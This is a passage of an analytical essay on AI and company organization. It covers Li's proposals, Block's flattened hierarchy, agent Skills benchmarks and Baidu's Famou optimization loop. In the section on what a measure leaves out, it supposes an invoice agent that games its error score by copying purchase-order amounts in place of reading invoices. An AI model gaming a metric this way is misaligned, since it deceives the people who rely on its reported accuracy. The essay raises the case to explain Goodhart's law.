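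Fixed jobs divide the work, but they also let outsiders see who is responsible and employees see what to learn in order to advance. The 钛媒体 column acknowledges this drawback of abandoning fixed jobs when it describes a job as a person's professional identity, reporting line and method of appraisal. It adds that someone who has tested software for three years will not be happy to hear that he is now also a product manager, designer and programmer.

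Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in "The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge" (1992) that specialization makes people more productive but harder to coordinate. Specialists misunderstand each other, wait for each other and pursue different interests. In their view, a company should keep dividing the work until the gain from one more specialist equals the added cost of coordination.

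A simple version of their model shows how AI could change the answer. Suppose *n* specialists share a piece of work. Specialization adds 12√*n* to each person's output, so each extra specialist helps less than the one before, and coordination takes away *n*. The net gain, 12√*n* − *n*, is largest when *n* is 36.

| | Gain from specialization | Cost of coordination | Best number of specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
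| Before AI | 12√*n* | *n* | 36 |
| AI halves the cost of coordination | 12√*n* | ½*n* | 144 |
| AI halves the gain from specialization | 6√*n* | *n* | 9 |
| AI does both | 6√*n* | ½*n* | 36 |

The numbers are invented, but the direction of each effect follows from the theory. AI reduces the gain from specialization when it supplies expertise that a person lacks, such as by helping a product manager write a working program. The company then needs fewer specialists for each piece of work, and jobs become broader, as Li predicts. When AI makes it easier for specialists to understand each other, as in the Dazi team, it becomes worthwhile to divide the work more finely. If AI does both to the same degree, the best division of labor in this model doesn't change.

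Becker and Murphy also thought that growing knowledge favors finer specialization, because no one can learn more than a small part of it. AI weakens that argument to the extent that it lets people use knowledge they haven't learned. But they may be unable to tell when the AI is wrong. A product manager who can't read a program has to either trust the agent that wrote it or bring back the handover by asking a programmer to check it.

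Luis Garicano explained layers similarly in "Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production" (2000). In his model, workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rare or difficult ones up to a few experts. This leaves the experts free for hard cases and avoids the waste of training everyone to solve problems that each of them meets once a year.

Suppose each clerk at an insurance company handles 50 claims a day and passes 20% (ten claims) to an expert who can deal with 100 a day. One expert can then support ten clerks. If AI gives the clerks enough knowledge to pass on only 5%, the same expert can support 40. The clerks have more responsibility, and the company needs fewer experts and perhaps fewer layers. This fits Li's prediction in May that each manager would oversee more people.

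Easier communication has the opposite effect on the clerks. If AI lets an expert answer 400 questions a day, the company can save on training and let its clerks pass 40% of their claims, or 20 a day, to experts, so one expert can support 20 clerks. The company still has fewer experts per clerk than before, but the clerks do less demanding work, so a flatter company does not necessarily give its employees broader jobs.

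We therefore can't predict from the theories which way AI will push a particular company. In the American firms that Bresnahan and colleagues studied, computer use was associated with broader jobs, which favors Li's view. But AI agents can also read, write and pass information between specialists much better than those computers could.

### Dorsey and Botha's company without middle managers

Jack Dorsey, who runs the American payments company Block, and the venture capitalist Roelof Botha published a related plan, *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, in March 2026. It describes hierarchy as a way to move information. They argue that one leader can manage only three to eight people, so a large organization needs many layers, and every layer slows information down. The Roman army had the same structure, with a leader for every eight soldiers and a centurion for every eighty.

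If AI lets each manager oversee twice as many people, a company needs fewer than half as many managers. With eight people to each manager, 4,096 workers need 512 first-line managers, 64 managers above them, eight above those, and one at the top, for a total of 585 managers in four layers. With 16 people to each manager, the same workers need 273 managers in three layers.

Dorsey and Botha want to go further and remove the permanent middle layers. Block would build a "world model", a continuously updated picture of what its staff are building, what is holding them up and where money and people are going. This model would give employees the information they used to get from a manager. A similar model of customers would let AI offer a restaurant a short-term loan before its slow season, without a product manager having planned it.

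Three roles would remain at Block. Individual contributors would build and run the system. A "directly responsible individual" would own a problem, such as the loss of merchants in one market, for perhaps 90 days and could draw people from several teams. "Player-coaches" would do technical work and help colleagues develop in their careers, taking over that part of a manager's job.

The 90-day problem owner is close to Li's task network, but it also specifies who is responsible and for how long, which Li's account does not. The plans differ on specialists. Li wants to merge jobs into broad ones, while Dorsey and Botha describe their individual contributors as deep specialists in one part of the system. Li's Builders rely on AI for expertise they don't have, whereas Block's specialists rely on it for coordination, so the two plans depend on different rows of the table above.

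Dorsey and Botha's account of hierarchy is also incomplete. They mention that the New York and Erie Railroad drew up the first organization chart in the mid-1850s, when train collisions were killing people. To prevent collisions, a railroad needs to know who is responsible for each stretch of track, as well as where its trains are. If Garicano is right that managers solve hard problems, a system that gives everyone more information replaces only part of what managers do. Dorsey and Botha leave ethical decisions, new situations and high-stakes moments to people "at the edge" of the company, but junior employees would normally take such cases to someone more senior.

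The plan depends on Block's circumstances too. Its employees work remotely, so software can already read records of their decisions and discussions, and its payment services give it data on both the buyer's and the seller's side of millions of transactions. A hospital or a builder, where staff settle much of the work by talking to each other, would first have to create such records.

### What happened at Block

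In February 2026, Dorsey announced that Block would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000, and Block published the essay setting out its plan a few weeks later, Munis (2026) reported in Fortune. By August, Dorsey was telling investors that Block shipped products faster with nearly half its staff gone and that other companies could do the same, according to *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026).

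In the third quarter, gross profit rose 22% from a year earlier to $3.2 billion, and spending on product development fell 11% to $636 million. 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, concludes from these figures that AI and automation are filling the gap left by the departed staff. But spending on salaries falls as soon as people leave, whether or not those who remain work in a better way.

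Growth in lending is a simpler explanation for the rise in profit. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the 92% jump in adjusted operating income almost entirely to lending by Cash App, Block's consumer payment service, whose consumer loans grew by 40% to $19 billion. The Reuters report *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026) also credits Cash App, along with steady consumer spending. Block might have made these loans under its old structure. Still, the cuts did not stop the company from growing, at least in the first two full quarters after them.

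On 4 November, the day after it reported these results, Block told more employees that it was eliminating their jobs. In February, Dorsey had justified the large cut by arguing that repeated rounds destroy morale, focus and trust. *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, Baller Alert's summary of Business Insider's reporting, quotes the notice as saying that Block was also "shifting some reporting lines", so the company still had reporting lines seven months after the essay. Dorsey and Botha had warned that the change would be difficult and that parts of it would probably break before they worked.

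Dorsey, like Li, now has a product to sell to companies that accept his argument. In November, Block launched Builderlab, a business platform based on tools it first built for its own staff.

### Spotify and Zappos

Companies tried to loosen their hierarchies long before AI agents existed. Spotify, the music streaming company, became known for "squads", small teams of people from different professions who work in short cycles. Squads resemble groups formed around a task, except that their members keep their professions. Zappos, an online shoe retailer, went further with Holacracy, a system that abolished management titles and distributed authority among roles, several of which one employee could hold.

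Dorsey and Botha report that Spotify moved back toward conventional management as it grew, and that many employees left Zappos. They also say the game developer Valve, which had no formal hierarchy, found it hard to extend this model beyond a few hundred people. In their view, these companies lacked a technology that could coordinate thousands of people, which AI can now do.

This explanation suits their case, and it may be true of Spotify, where more teams meant more coordination. It fits Zappos less well. People rarely quit because information travels slowly, but they may quit when they lose a title they worked for or can no longer see how to earn a promotion. An AI system that keeps everyone informed would not solve that problem. Baidu could face it too, since an experienced tester and a new graduate in its digital-human unit now have the same role. The unit could still give them different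 pay and ranks, but it would need a new way to measure what the tester's experience is worth.

The failures also don't rule out Li's plan. Spotify and Zappos had no agents that could write a program or draft a contract, so their teams still needed a person for each kind of expertise. A group of three can now do work that once needed ten people, and small groups need less hierarchy. Li's plan is therefore more plausible for a small team like the one at Yijian than for a company with tens of thousands of employees, where the groups must also coordinate with each other.

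### What remains for managers

*The agentic organization*, a September 2025 article from the consulting firm McKinsey, describes a version of this idea in which people and AI agents work side by side and each additional piece of work costs almost nothing. A later McKinsey article, *Rethink management and talent for agentic AI*, recommends less emphasis on skills in one discipline and more on applying knowledge across several, which matches Li's support for broader jobs. The claim about cost is harder to reconcile with the complaints Li heard from executives about their token bills. At a Fortune conference in October 2026, the finance chief of the software company Synopsys said that the cost of AI "was pretty reasonable until it wasn't."

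McKinsey imagines teams of two to five people who direct 50 to 100 agents, according to The Scaffold, a newsletter. If five people direct 50 agents and each agent produces 20 results a day, the team has 1,000 results to check. Even if its members did nothing else for eight hours, they could spend only 2.4 minutes on each result. With two people and 100 agents, the time falls to about 29 seconds. The team would have to check a sample or use other agents as checkers, and accept that some mistakes will get through, which is reasonable for product descriptions but not for loan decisions or medical advice.

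The economist He Fan, who spoke at a side session of Baidu World, gives managers a larger role than Dorsey and Botha do. He also expects a changing network to replace the pyramid, but according to 紫牛新闻, he says managers will design processes, make judgments and bear responsibility instead of handing out tasks. In the shoe shop, such a manager would decide which of the agent's findings a person should check, choose between a cheaper boot and a wider one, and answer to the owner if returns kept rising.

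Block has built a collaboration platform, Buzz, that addresses part of this problem. Buzz lets agents join as members alongside employees and logs each agent's actions under that agent's own identity, according to PYMNTS's *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026). If an agent sends a customer the wrong refund, the company can tell from the log which agent did it. But a company can't discipline an agent or hold it liable, so it also has to record which employee gave the agent that task and the authority to issue refunds.

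Amrita Ahuja, Block's chief financial and operating officer, expects AI agents to appear on organization charts next to the company's units. In *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (Rogelberg, 2026), she says that agents, like people, have to develop over time and need to understand goals that may change. She expects employees to train and deploy the agents. Someone at Block will therefore have to set an agent's goals, check its work and decide when it can take on more, which is much of what a manager does for a new employee.

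## Can employees' know-how be stored for colleagues and AI agents to use?

Companies can store part of what their employees know, and AI agents do better work with instructions from experts. Storing know-how works best for routines that an expert could explain but nobody has written down. Judgment that an expert can't put into words needs another method, usually training a model on many past cases. Li's further claim, that rivals cannot copy, poach or buy the stored know-how, is much weaker.

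The second principle also supports the first. When one person in Baidu's digital-human unit takes over a tester's work, she needs to know what the testers knew, and they may be busy or have left the company.

### Unwritten knowledge and knowledge that resists writing

"We can know more than we can tell," the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in "The Tacit Dimension" (1966). One of his examples was riding a bicycle. Cyclists stay upright by steering toward the side on which they are falling, and the slower they ride, the more sharply they must turn. For a given lean, the curvature of the turn is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists follow this formula without knowing it, and memorizing it doesn't teach a beginner to ride.

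In the 1990s the Japanese management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka described how companies use such knowledge. People pick it up by working side by side, put it into words, combine it with other written knowledge, and practice the result until they can do it without thinking about it. In his best-known case, the electronics company Matsushita was developing a bread-making machine in the 1980s, but the dough came out badly. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, trained with the head baker of an Osaka hotel and noticed that he stretched the dough in a particular way. After about a year of trial and error, she and the engineers reproduced the movement with ribs inside the machine.

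Rodrigo Ribeiro and Harry Collins disputed this account in "The Bread-Making Machine" (2007), arguing that the machine does not contain the baker's knowledge, because its makers and users still supply much of the judgment that a baker would. Li's second principle mainly requires Nonaka's step of putting know-how into words, which took an apprenticeship and a year of engineering at Matsushita.

爱范儿 gives two examples of the know-how Li has in mind: why an experienced salesperson drops a lead that looks good, and why an old engineer checks one possible fault before the others. The engineer may be able to explain that the part often fails and takes two minutes to inspect, in which case the company only has to ask. The salesperson may be right that the customer "didn't seem serious" but unable to name the signs. If the company presses her for a rule, she may give one that she doesn't follow.

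### From an expert's routine to a Skill

According to 紫牛新闻, Baidu vice-president Chen Yang listed four obstacles at a side session of Baidu World: AI doesn't understand the organization's context, it can't get into business processes, experience is hard to keep, and abilities are hard to reproduce. Baidu's answers are shared Workspaces, business systems that agents can operate, Skills, and a company-wide effort to put them into use.

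A Skill is a stored package of instructions and files that an agent loads to do a particular kind of work. The AI company Anthropic published the format in October 2025, and other agent platforms adopted it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Skill as a folder with one required text file, SKILL.md, containing instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also hold programs, templates, reference documents and worked examples. Half of the public Skills examined in the study had instructions shorter than about 1,200 tokens, roughly two pages.

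The agent first sees only each Skill's name and short description, and opens the full file when the description matches its task. The instructions can then affect how the agent plans, which tools it uses, what it checks and when it stops, as *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) explains. Skills don't change the underlying model, so a company can correct one by editing a text file.

Suppose a supermarket chain has a refrigeration technician who finds faults faster than anyone else. A colleague watches her handle several alarms, asks why she does each thing, and turns the answers into this invented Skill:

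| Part of the Skill | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Freezer temperature alarm |
| When to use it | A freezer cabinet in a store reports a temperature above −15 °C |
| Step 1 | Look up the last defrost. If it ended less than 40 minutes ago, wait and read the temperature again |
| Step 2 | Compare the other cabinets on the same compressor. If all are warm, report a compressor fault |
| Step 3 | If only one is warm, ask the store to check its door for ice, and then its fan |
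| Limits | Do not use for medicine. If a cabinet stays above −12 °C for two hours, call a technician |
| Attached program | Draws the temperatures of all cabinets on one chart |

The chain puts the Skill in a Workspace with the technicians, their agents, the manuals and the temperature records. When an alarm comes in, an agent matches it to the Skill's description, loads the file and works through the steps. The agent needs the Workspace as well as the Skill, because it can't complete the first step without the temperature records.

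A year later the chain buys cabinets that need 60 minutes to cool down after a defrost. The agent sends technicians on needless visits until somebody changes the wait in the Skill from 40 minutes to 60 for the new model. The Skill therefore needs an owner who will notice that the needless visits involve the new cabinets and know which line to correct.

The technician can also hear when a compressor is about to fail, but she can't describe the sound well enough for anyone else to recognize it. To store that ability, the chain would have to record hundreds of compressors, note which ones failed, and train a model on the recordings.

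### What Baidu and two power companies have done

Baidu's main internal example is dodo, an AI assistant for its employees. 紫牛新闻 reports that a team of just over ten people built it, and that it reaches more than 90% of employees and has handled more than ten million conversations. The contributed 钛媒体 column says it reached 99% of regular employees seven months after launch. Both figures could be correct if the first also counts interns or contract staff, but neither source explains how Baidu counted, and an employee counted as reached may rarely use dodo.

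Ten million conversations would be a little over 300 per person in a company of 30,000. The total doesn't show how often dodo gave an employee something a colleague had learned rather than an answer any chatbot could have given. The dodo team also adapted more than 300 internal platforms so that AI can use them, and that work may matter more. Li had said in May that connecting data, workflows and systems was the hardest part for companies.

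The digital-human unit stored 130 Skills and 729 other items of knowledge in the third quarter of 2026, according to 爱范儿. That is about one new Skill for every four rounds of product development. At this pace a company soon has many Skills that overlap or contradict each other, especially if each team writes its own. Baidu made a similar mistake with AI models. Li told Yang Yuanqing that Baidu at first let its departments train their own, which scattered its resources, and later gave the job to one dedicated team, according to 中华网's *李彦宏再谈AI转型的坑* (2026), which draws on a report by the business news service Yicai.

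The 钛媒体 column describes a version of the Dazi agent outside Baidu, at China Southern Power Grid, which supplies power to more than 200 million people in five provinces. The distribution network in one of them, Guangxi, had more than 8,000 permanent faults in 2025. Traditionally, an experienced employee pieced together the evidence for each fault, which took at least an hour and often led to mistakes. At one hour each, 8,000 faults add up to about four or five full-time jobs, so the labor saved would be small for a company of that size. The agent would be worth more if it helped crews restore power sooner or sent fewer of them to the wrong place. We would need to know how often its diagnosis matched the cause the crew found to judge how well it works.

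In the China Youth Daily article *科技“搭档”助电力青年守护万家灯火* (谭, 2026), staff at another company, State Grid's branch in the city of Wuxi, describe in more detail how they made a Skill. Substation workers follow "operation tickets", which list every switching step in order. One employee writes the ticket and another checks it. Large operations can take more than a hundred steps, and teams may write 100 tickets in a day. The Skill lets an agent log in to the ticket system, apply 64 rules to the last two weeks' tickets and produce a report in eight to ten minutes.

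The developers considered three ways to get the rules. An agent could extract them from management documents, but it had trouble finding the essential points and missed the unwritten knowledge of people on site. AI could also infer them from more than 10,000 past tickets, which were realistic and varied, but the resulting rules were incomplete. In the end, experts wrote the rules, which also made them easier to control and maintain.

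The Skill has a success rate above 98%, and all 11 of the center's operating teams use it. 谭 doesn't define success. The center has carried out more than 160,000 tickets since January 2020, or about 2,000 a month. If the rate refers to individual tickets, the agent could get up to 40 wrong each month. Safety procedures forbid leaving the check entirely to AI, and employees still review the tickets.

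### Learning from cases instead of rules

Sometimes even experts can't write enough rules to cover every case. A voltage sag is a drop in voltage that lasts between a few thousandths and a few tenths of a second. Households hardly notice it, but it can disrupt precision manufacturing. Finding the cause from the recorded waveform takes years of experience, and experts sometimes disagree. Rule-based software works poorly because the waveforms vary so much.

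China Southern Power Grid's research institute therefore trained a model on several thousand cases that people had labeled. 叶 (2026) describes the system in the Science and Technology Daily article *电压暂降“AI侦探”上岗*. The model measures dozens of features of a voltage sag, such as its depth and length, and classifies the fault. A generative model then works out the likely cause and source and recommends a remedy, which people review. An analysis that used to take hours now takes minutes, and the system agrees with experts more than 90% of the time. The institute began a trial in all five provinces on 31 July 2026. This project is separate from Baidu's.

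The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied the same approach on a larger scale in "Generative AI at Work" (2025). A software company gave its customer service staff an AI assistant trained on past conversations and on data about which had gone well and which employees performed best. It suggested replies while they typed, which they could use or ignore. The company introduced the assistant at different times for different employees, so the economists could compare those who had it with those who didn't yet.

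Among 5,172 employees, the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. Newer and less skilled employees became faster and better. With the assistant, employees with two months' experience did as well as unassisted employees with more than six months' experience. The best employees became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

The less skilled employees also began to word their messages more like the most skilled employees did. When the assistant broke down, employees who had used it still worked faster than they had before using it, so they had apparently learned from it. This is the strongest evidence for Li's second principle, because it shows one group's methods spreading to another without anyone having to describe them.

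But customer service suits this approach unusually well. Each conversation leaves a complete written record and either solves the customer's problem or doesn't. A salesperson who decides not to pursue a lead leaves no such record, and the company never finds out what would have happened if she had pursued it.

### Do Skills improve agents' work?

Li and colleagues gave agents 87 tasks in eight fields. Most of the tasks would take a specialist one to four hours. The agents attempted each task with and without Skills that experts had prepared, and a program checked the results. Across 18 combinations of AI model and agent software, Skills raised the average share of tasks passed from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

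The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points. Office work gained 12.6 points and software engineering 11.6. In finance, Skills raised the pass rate from 19.1% to only 33.3%, so agents with expert instructions still failed two tasks out of three. The average probably overstates the benefit for ordinary work, because the researchers rejected candidate tasks on which Skills made no measurable difference.

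Skills of compact or standard length raised the pass rate by about 20 points, while comprehensive documentation raised it by only 0.7 points. A company that simply uploads its manuals should expect very little improvement. Skills made the results worse on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure or replaced a better method the agent would have chosen itself, and others sent it to a tool it couldn't get to work.

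When Li and colleagues had agents running on three leading models write their own Skills, the agents passed 8 to 12 percentage points fewer tasks than with no Skills. Some never opened the files they had written, some had less effort left for the task after writing them, and some followed confident instructions that were wrong. *SoK* (2026) reports that the loss was only 1.3 points in an earlier version of the benchmark, so its size depends heavily on the setup. But the agents in Wuxi also failed to find all the rules, even with 10,000 real tickets to learn from. Agents may be more useful as editors, since *SkillCT* (2026) cites evidence that revising imperfect Skills after trial runs improves results.

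A large library creates another problem, which Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, measured on 84 tasks from SkillsBench. They collected about 34,000 public Skills and made it gradually harder for agents to find the right ones. These are the results for the model Claude Opus 4.6:

| Skills available to the agent | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Expert Skills, with an instruction to load all of them | 55.4% |
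| Expert Skills, which the agent may load or ignore | 51.2% |
| Expert Skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| Expert Skills somewhere in the library of 34,000 | 40.1% |
| The library without the expert Skills | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

Skills added 20 points under the best conditions but less than five when the agent had to search the library for them, even though the library contained the right ones. Two weaker models did slightly worse with the library of general Skills than with no Skills. Newer models may search better, but the result matters to Baidu, which has more than 20,000 Skills. Workspaces could help by giving an agent the few dozen Skills its team uses, so it rarely has to search the rest.

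Liu and colleagues also object that the expert Skills fit the tasks too closely. For a task about floods, the Skills supplied the data source, the address of the flood thresholds and parts of the program, which together came close to a solution. SkillsBench replies that it required general expertise and rejected Skills that gave away answers. A close fit is less of a problem for a company than for researchers. The supermarket chain, for example, gets the same freezer alarm every week and wants a Skill that fits it exactly.

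*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines why Skills help. In 65.7% of the cases it classified, the Skill kept the agent to a stable procedure, and in only 4.5% did it mainly supply explicit knowledge. So a Skill often works like a checklist for a surgeon who already knows every item on it. That is useful, but it differs somewhat from Li's idea of a company passing on experience that outsiders lack.

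### Can rivals copy, poach or buy it?

红星资本局 reports that Li called organizational intelligence a company's deepest moat. How well it protects a company depends on whether a rival tries to copy the know-how, hire away the people who have it or buy a substitute.

If Baidu's Skills are about as long as public ones, the instructions in all 20,000 take up roughly 100 megabytes, which fits on any phone. Skills also work with different AI models, so a thief could use them the same day.

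Still, a stolen Skill may be of little use elsewhere, because many will refer to the company's own systems, customers and equipment. Collins found in the 1970s that laboratories could not build a new type of laser from published descriptions alone, and succeeded only when they had contact with people who had already built one. The know-how that is hardest to copy is therefore the part that nobody has managed to write down, which Li's platform can't store as text.

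If a rival poaches the refrigeration technician, her old employer keeps her Skill and so loses less than it otherwise would. The rival still gains everything she knows, including what she could never explain. Her old employer may also lose the only person who would have noticed that the 40 minutes no longer applied.

Rivals can also get Skills from public collections, where SkillsBench counted about two million. *mimeo* (2026) presents a system that builds Skills from what experts have said in public, though it doesn't claim to capture their tacit knowledge. A rival can also buy a better model. In SkillsBench, the strongest combination passed 51.5% of the tasks without any Skills, slightly more than the average combination passed with them. Skills helped less in software engineering, where models had already learned much of the expertise in training. A company's know-how in such fields could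 lose most of its value when the next model comes out.

A new model lacks private information, such as how a particular customer reacts to a late delivery or which of the chain's freezers ice up in August. A company that keeps adding to this information and correcting it has an advantage over a rival with last year's copy. That advantage would come from the company's data and the people who maintain the Skills, and the company would lose it if those people stopped.

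### Why employees might keep their know-how to themselves

An employee who records a rare skill may make it easier for the company to replace her or pay her less. Suppose the technician earns $8,000 a year more than her colleagues because only she can diagnose difficult faults, and a Skill containing her method would save the chain $30,000 a year. If she would lose the extra pay by sharing her method, she is better off not sharing it. A yearly payment between $8,000 and $30,000 would leave both her and the chain better off, but a single bonus of $5,000 would not make up for her lost pay unless she was about to retire.

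Paying for Skills is difficult because managers can't easily tell a good one from a bad one. A reluctant expert can write forty thorough-looking pages that omit the two checks that matter. Going by the SkillsBench results, a document like that would barely help an agent even if its writer had held nothing back. A company that pays by the number of Skills will reward her anyway. It would do better to run an agent on past cases with and without her Skill, as SkillsBench did, and base the payment on the difference in performance.

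Baidu presents the exchange as good for both sides. Luo Yu, who heads its organization and talent development, said that individual breakthroughs become the organization's assets, and that each person's abilities then start from what the organization has accumulated, according to 紫牛新闻. A new employee does benefit, because she receives far more than she contributes. The customer service study suggests that the best employees benefit less, since their conversations taught the assistant but they gained little from it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond asked whether companies should pay workers for the data they provide. Baidu gave the dodo team its highest award, worth a million dollars, according to the 钛媒体 column, but that rewarded the people who built the assistant, not the much larger group of employees whose experience fills it.

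The power workers in Wuxi had better reasons to help, because checking tickets was a burden during busy periods and safety rules guaranteed that people would stay involved. Wang Jianing, one of the developers, compared trusting AI to trusting a new employee, whose limits colleagues learn over time. Employees who do nothing but such checks, and whose jobs no rule protects, have less reason to help.

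Ownership is also complicated, because a Skill can contain both text and software, and China's copyright law treats them differently. An employee who writes something as part of her job normally owns the copyright, and her employer has priority in using it within its business. If she makes software mainly with the employer's resources and under its responsibility, the employer owns most of the rights. Employers will therefore want to settle ownership by contract. Copyright covers only the wording, so a rival may use the same order of checks if it describes them in its own words.

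Trade-secret law can protect the method itself if it has commercial value and is not publicly known, and if the company has taken steps to keep it secret. Those steps conflict with Li's aim of making know-how available to everyone in the company. The supermarket chain could let every technician open the freezer Skill, but log each use and block bulk downloads. It could restrict a Skill for negotiating with suppliers to the few people who need it, but colleagues without access would have to learn the same lessons themselves.

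## Can a measured workflow keep improving itself?

A workflow can keep improving for many rounds if a company can score its results quickly, cheaply and objectively, but it improves only on what the score measures. So Li's formula, "measurable + Looping = continuous evolution", suits some work well but can mislead a company whose most important results appear in its data late, rarely or not at all.

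### One round of a loop

Suppose a wholesaler has an AI agent that enters 2,000 supplier invoices a month into its accounts. The finance team first decides to measure the share of invoices on which the amount entered differs from the purchase order. The agent enters a month's invoices, and a program scores them. An employee then looks for a common cause of the errors and finds that the agent often counts the delivery charge twice when a supplier prints it below the total.

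She adds a line about this to the agent's instructions, which the company may store as a Skill. Before anyone uses the new version, she runs it on old invoices whose correct amounts she knows. She includes some that the agent got right before, because a change can fix one error and cause another. If the new version makes fewer errors overall, it replaces the old one and the next round begins.

A company that reuses its experience without this feedback has only a more advanced form of automation, 爱范儿 argues.

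Li described the loop more loosely at the APEC summit. The Beijing News report *百度李彦宏：中小企业要具备与AI相匹配的组织能力* (林, 2026) paraphrases him as saying that more use brings more data and more data makes the model smarter, until AI evolves by itself. This version leaves out the measure. Use alone produces only records, and an agent can't learn where it went wrong from a year of invoices unless somebody marks the wrong ones.

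Chance can hide an improvement even when the measure is good. If 8% of the 2,000 invoices contain errors, that is 160 a month, and a fix that removes a tenth of them prevents 16. But chance alone typically shifts the difference between two months by about 17, so in roughly one month out of six the count would rise even though the workflow had improved. Testing both versions on the same old invoices removes most of this noise. A team with 50 cases a month and no way to rerun old ones would need decades to confirm an improvement of this size.

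### How Famou searches for better programs

Baidu's most developed loop is Famou (伐谋), an agent it launched in November 2025 and also sells. According to 毕 (2026), in *一个应用，覆盖一万种场景*, an article for the technology site 智东西, human experts still set the goal, the constraints and the criteria for judging a solution, and the AI searches for solutions and compares them.

*The FM Agent* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Several AI agents first write a varied set of programs that attempt the problem. A separate program, the evaluator, runs each one and scores it. For a crane schedule, the evaluator might calculate how long a simulated ship would spend at the quay. Famou then picks promising programs as "parents", has a language model alter or combine them, and scores the new programs.

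The programs are divided into separate "islands" that develop independently and occasionally exchange programs, so that one early success doesn't take over the whole population. Experts can watch the scores and steer the search in ordinary language, for example by telling it to put speed first.

Programmers have evolved programs by selection since at least the early 1990s, but the early systems changed code at random and usually broke it. A language model can propose changes that make sense. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) traces this newer research through two Google DeepMind systems: FunSearch, which searched for programs that solve mathematical problems, and AlphaEvolve, which extended the idea to designing algorithms. OpenEvolve is a free implementation of AlphaEvolve.

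How a system loops matters a great deal. Li, Wu and colleagues compared three systems that used the same language model on ten hard optimization problems from programming contests. A system that kept refining its own answer scored 1,201, one built specially for such contests scored 1,879, and Famou scored 1,976. All three repeated their work with feedback, so Li's formula leaves out much of what produced the difference.

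Progress can also be uneven. In another test, Famou looked for better ways to summarize customers' payment histories to predict credit card defaults. Its score rose from 0.7951 to 0.7981 over 53 rounds. It gained very little between rounds 7 and 35, then made 40% of its total gain in the last 18 rounds. A manager watching the score level off could not have known whether it would rise again.

机器之心's *AI自进化不止刷榜！百度智能云把RSI带进产业一线* (2026) presents Baidu's work as recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. In the published design, however, Famou mainly improves the candidate programs. The language model that proposes them stays the same, so a port that gets a better crane schedule doesn't also get a better AI model.

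### A port, a shop and a data team

Stowage at the port of Qingdao, one of Li's examples at the APEC summit, means choosing a place on the ship for each container. The plan has to keep the ship stable and avoid putting a container under others that leave the ship later, since reaching it would take extra moves. Stowage suits a loop very well because a computer can count the extra moves in each candidate plan without loading any containers.

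宋 (2026), in *AI“入港”，山东港口青岛港向智而行*, an article in the Science and Technology Daily, describes a stowage agent at the port of Qingdao that must satisfy more than 300 fixed constraints. The agent learned from tens of millions of records of past operations and went through 500 rounds of search. It now plans the stowage of a ship that holds 24,000 standard containers in less than five minutes, which used to take an experienced planner three to five hours. The article reports a 263-fold speedup, but that would require finishing a plan in about a minute. A five-minute plan is only 36 to 60 times faster.

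These figures don't confirm Li's claim about Baidu's agents. 宋 credits the port with developing the agent and mentions neither Baidu nor Famou. The figures also compare the agent with a human planner, whereas Li claimed a gain over conventional algorithms. The China Youth Daily gives no figures for that gain. Drawing up a plan faster also doesn't necessarily get the ship out of port sooner.

Li also gives no figures for his retail example, restocking. A shop knows what it ordered and what it sold, but a loop that compares only those two numbers doesn't count customers who found the shelf empty. Suppose a bakery orders 20 loaves and sells out by noon, although 35 customers wanted one. The order gets a perfect score. If the bakery orders 18 the next day and sells them all, the score is still perfect. The loop needs another measure, such as when the shelf became empty.

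Baidu compares its two-person driving-data team with a traditional team of ten. 紫牛新闻 adds that "digital employees" now inspect the data around the clock and find problems in less than five minutes instead of more than two hours. The benefit depends on how long the repair takes. If it takes two days, faster detection shortens the total from 50 hours to about 48. The figures also don't measure the accuracy of the data, which matters most for a car that has to recognize pedestrians.

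These accounts describe AI doing work faster than people or older software did, but none gives results for successive rounds, so they don't show a workflow that keeps improving. Baidu says it is extending loops from research and development to the rest of the organization. Software development is a natural place to start because programmers already write automated tests for their work.

### What the measure leaves out

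Suppose each monthly round at the wholesaler removes a tenth of the errors that the measure can see. If it sees all of them, the error rate falls from 8% to 2.3% in a year. But comparing amounts with purchase orders can't reveal whether the agent charged an invoice to the right department. If half of the errors are of that kind, the finance team gets a very different result:

| Rounds completed | Error rate if the measure sees every error | Measured rate if it sees only half | True rate if it sees only half |
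|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| 6 | 4.3% | 2.1% | 6.1% |
| 12 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| 24 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 4.3% |

After 12 rounds, the measured error rate has fallen by almost three quarters, but the true rate has fallen by only a little over a third. The measure caught half of all errors at the start and now catches about one in five, because the loop removes only the errors that the measure detects. The errors it misses keep the true rate from falling below 4%, however long the loop runs.

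The result is worse if a change can improve the score without improving the work. The wholesaler's agent could copy each amount from the purchase order instead of reading the invoice. The measured error rate would drop to zero, and the company would no longer notice when a supplier charged the wrong price.

This is an example of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

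It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a measured workflow has really improved. 宋 reports that employees' safety violations at the port of Qingdao fell by 32% after it introduced a system of AI models that monitors 95% of the terminal. Closer monitoring would normally catch more violations, so the fall is encouraging, but employees may also have learned where the cameras don't reach.

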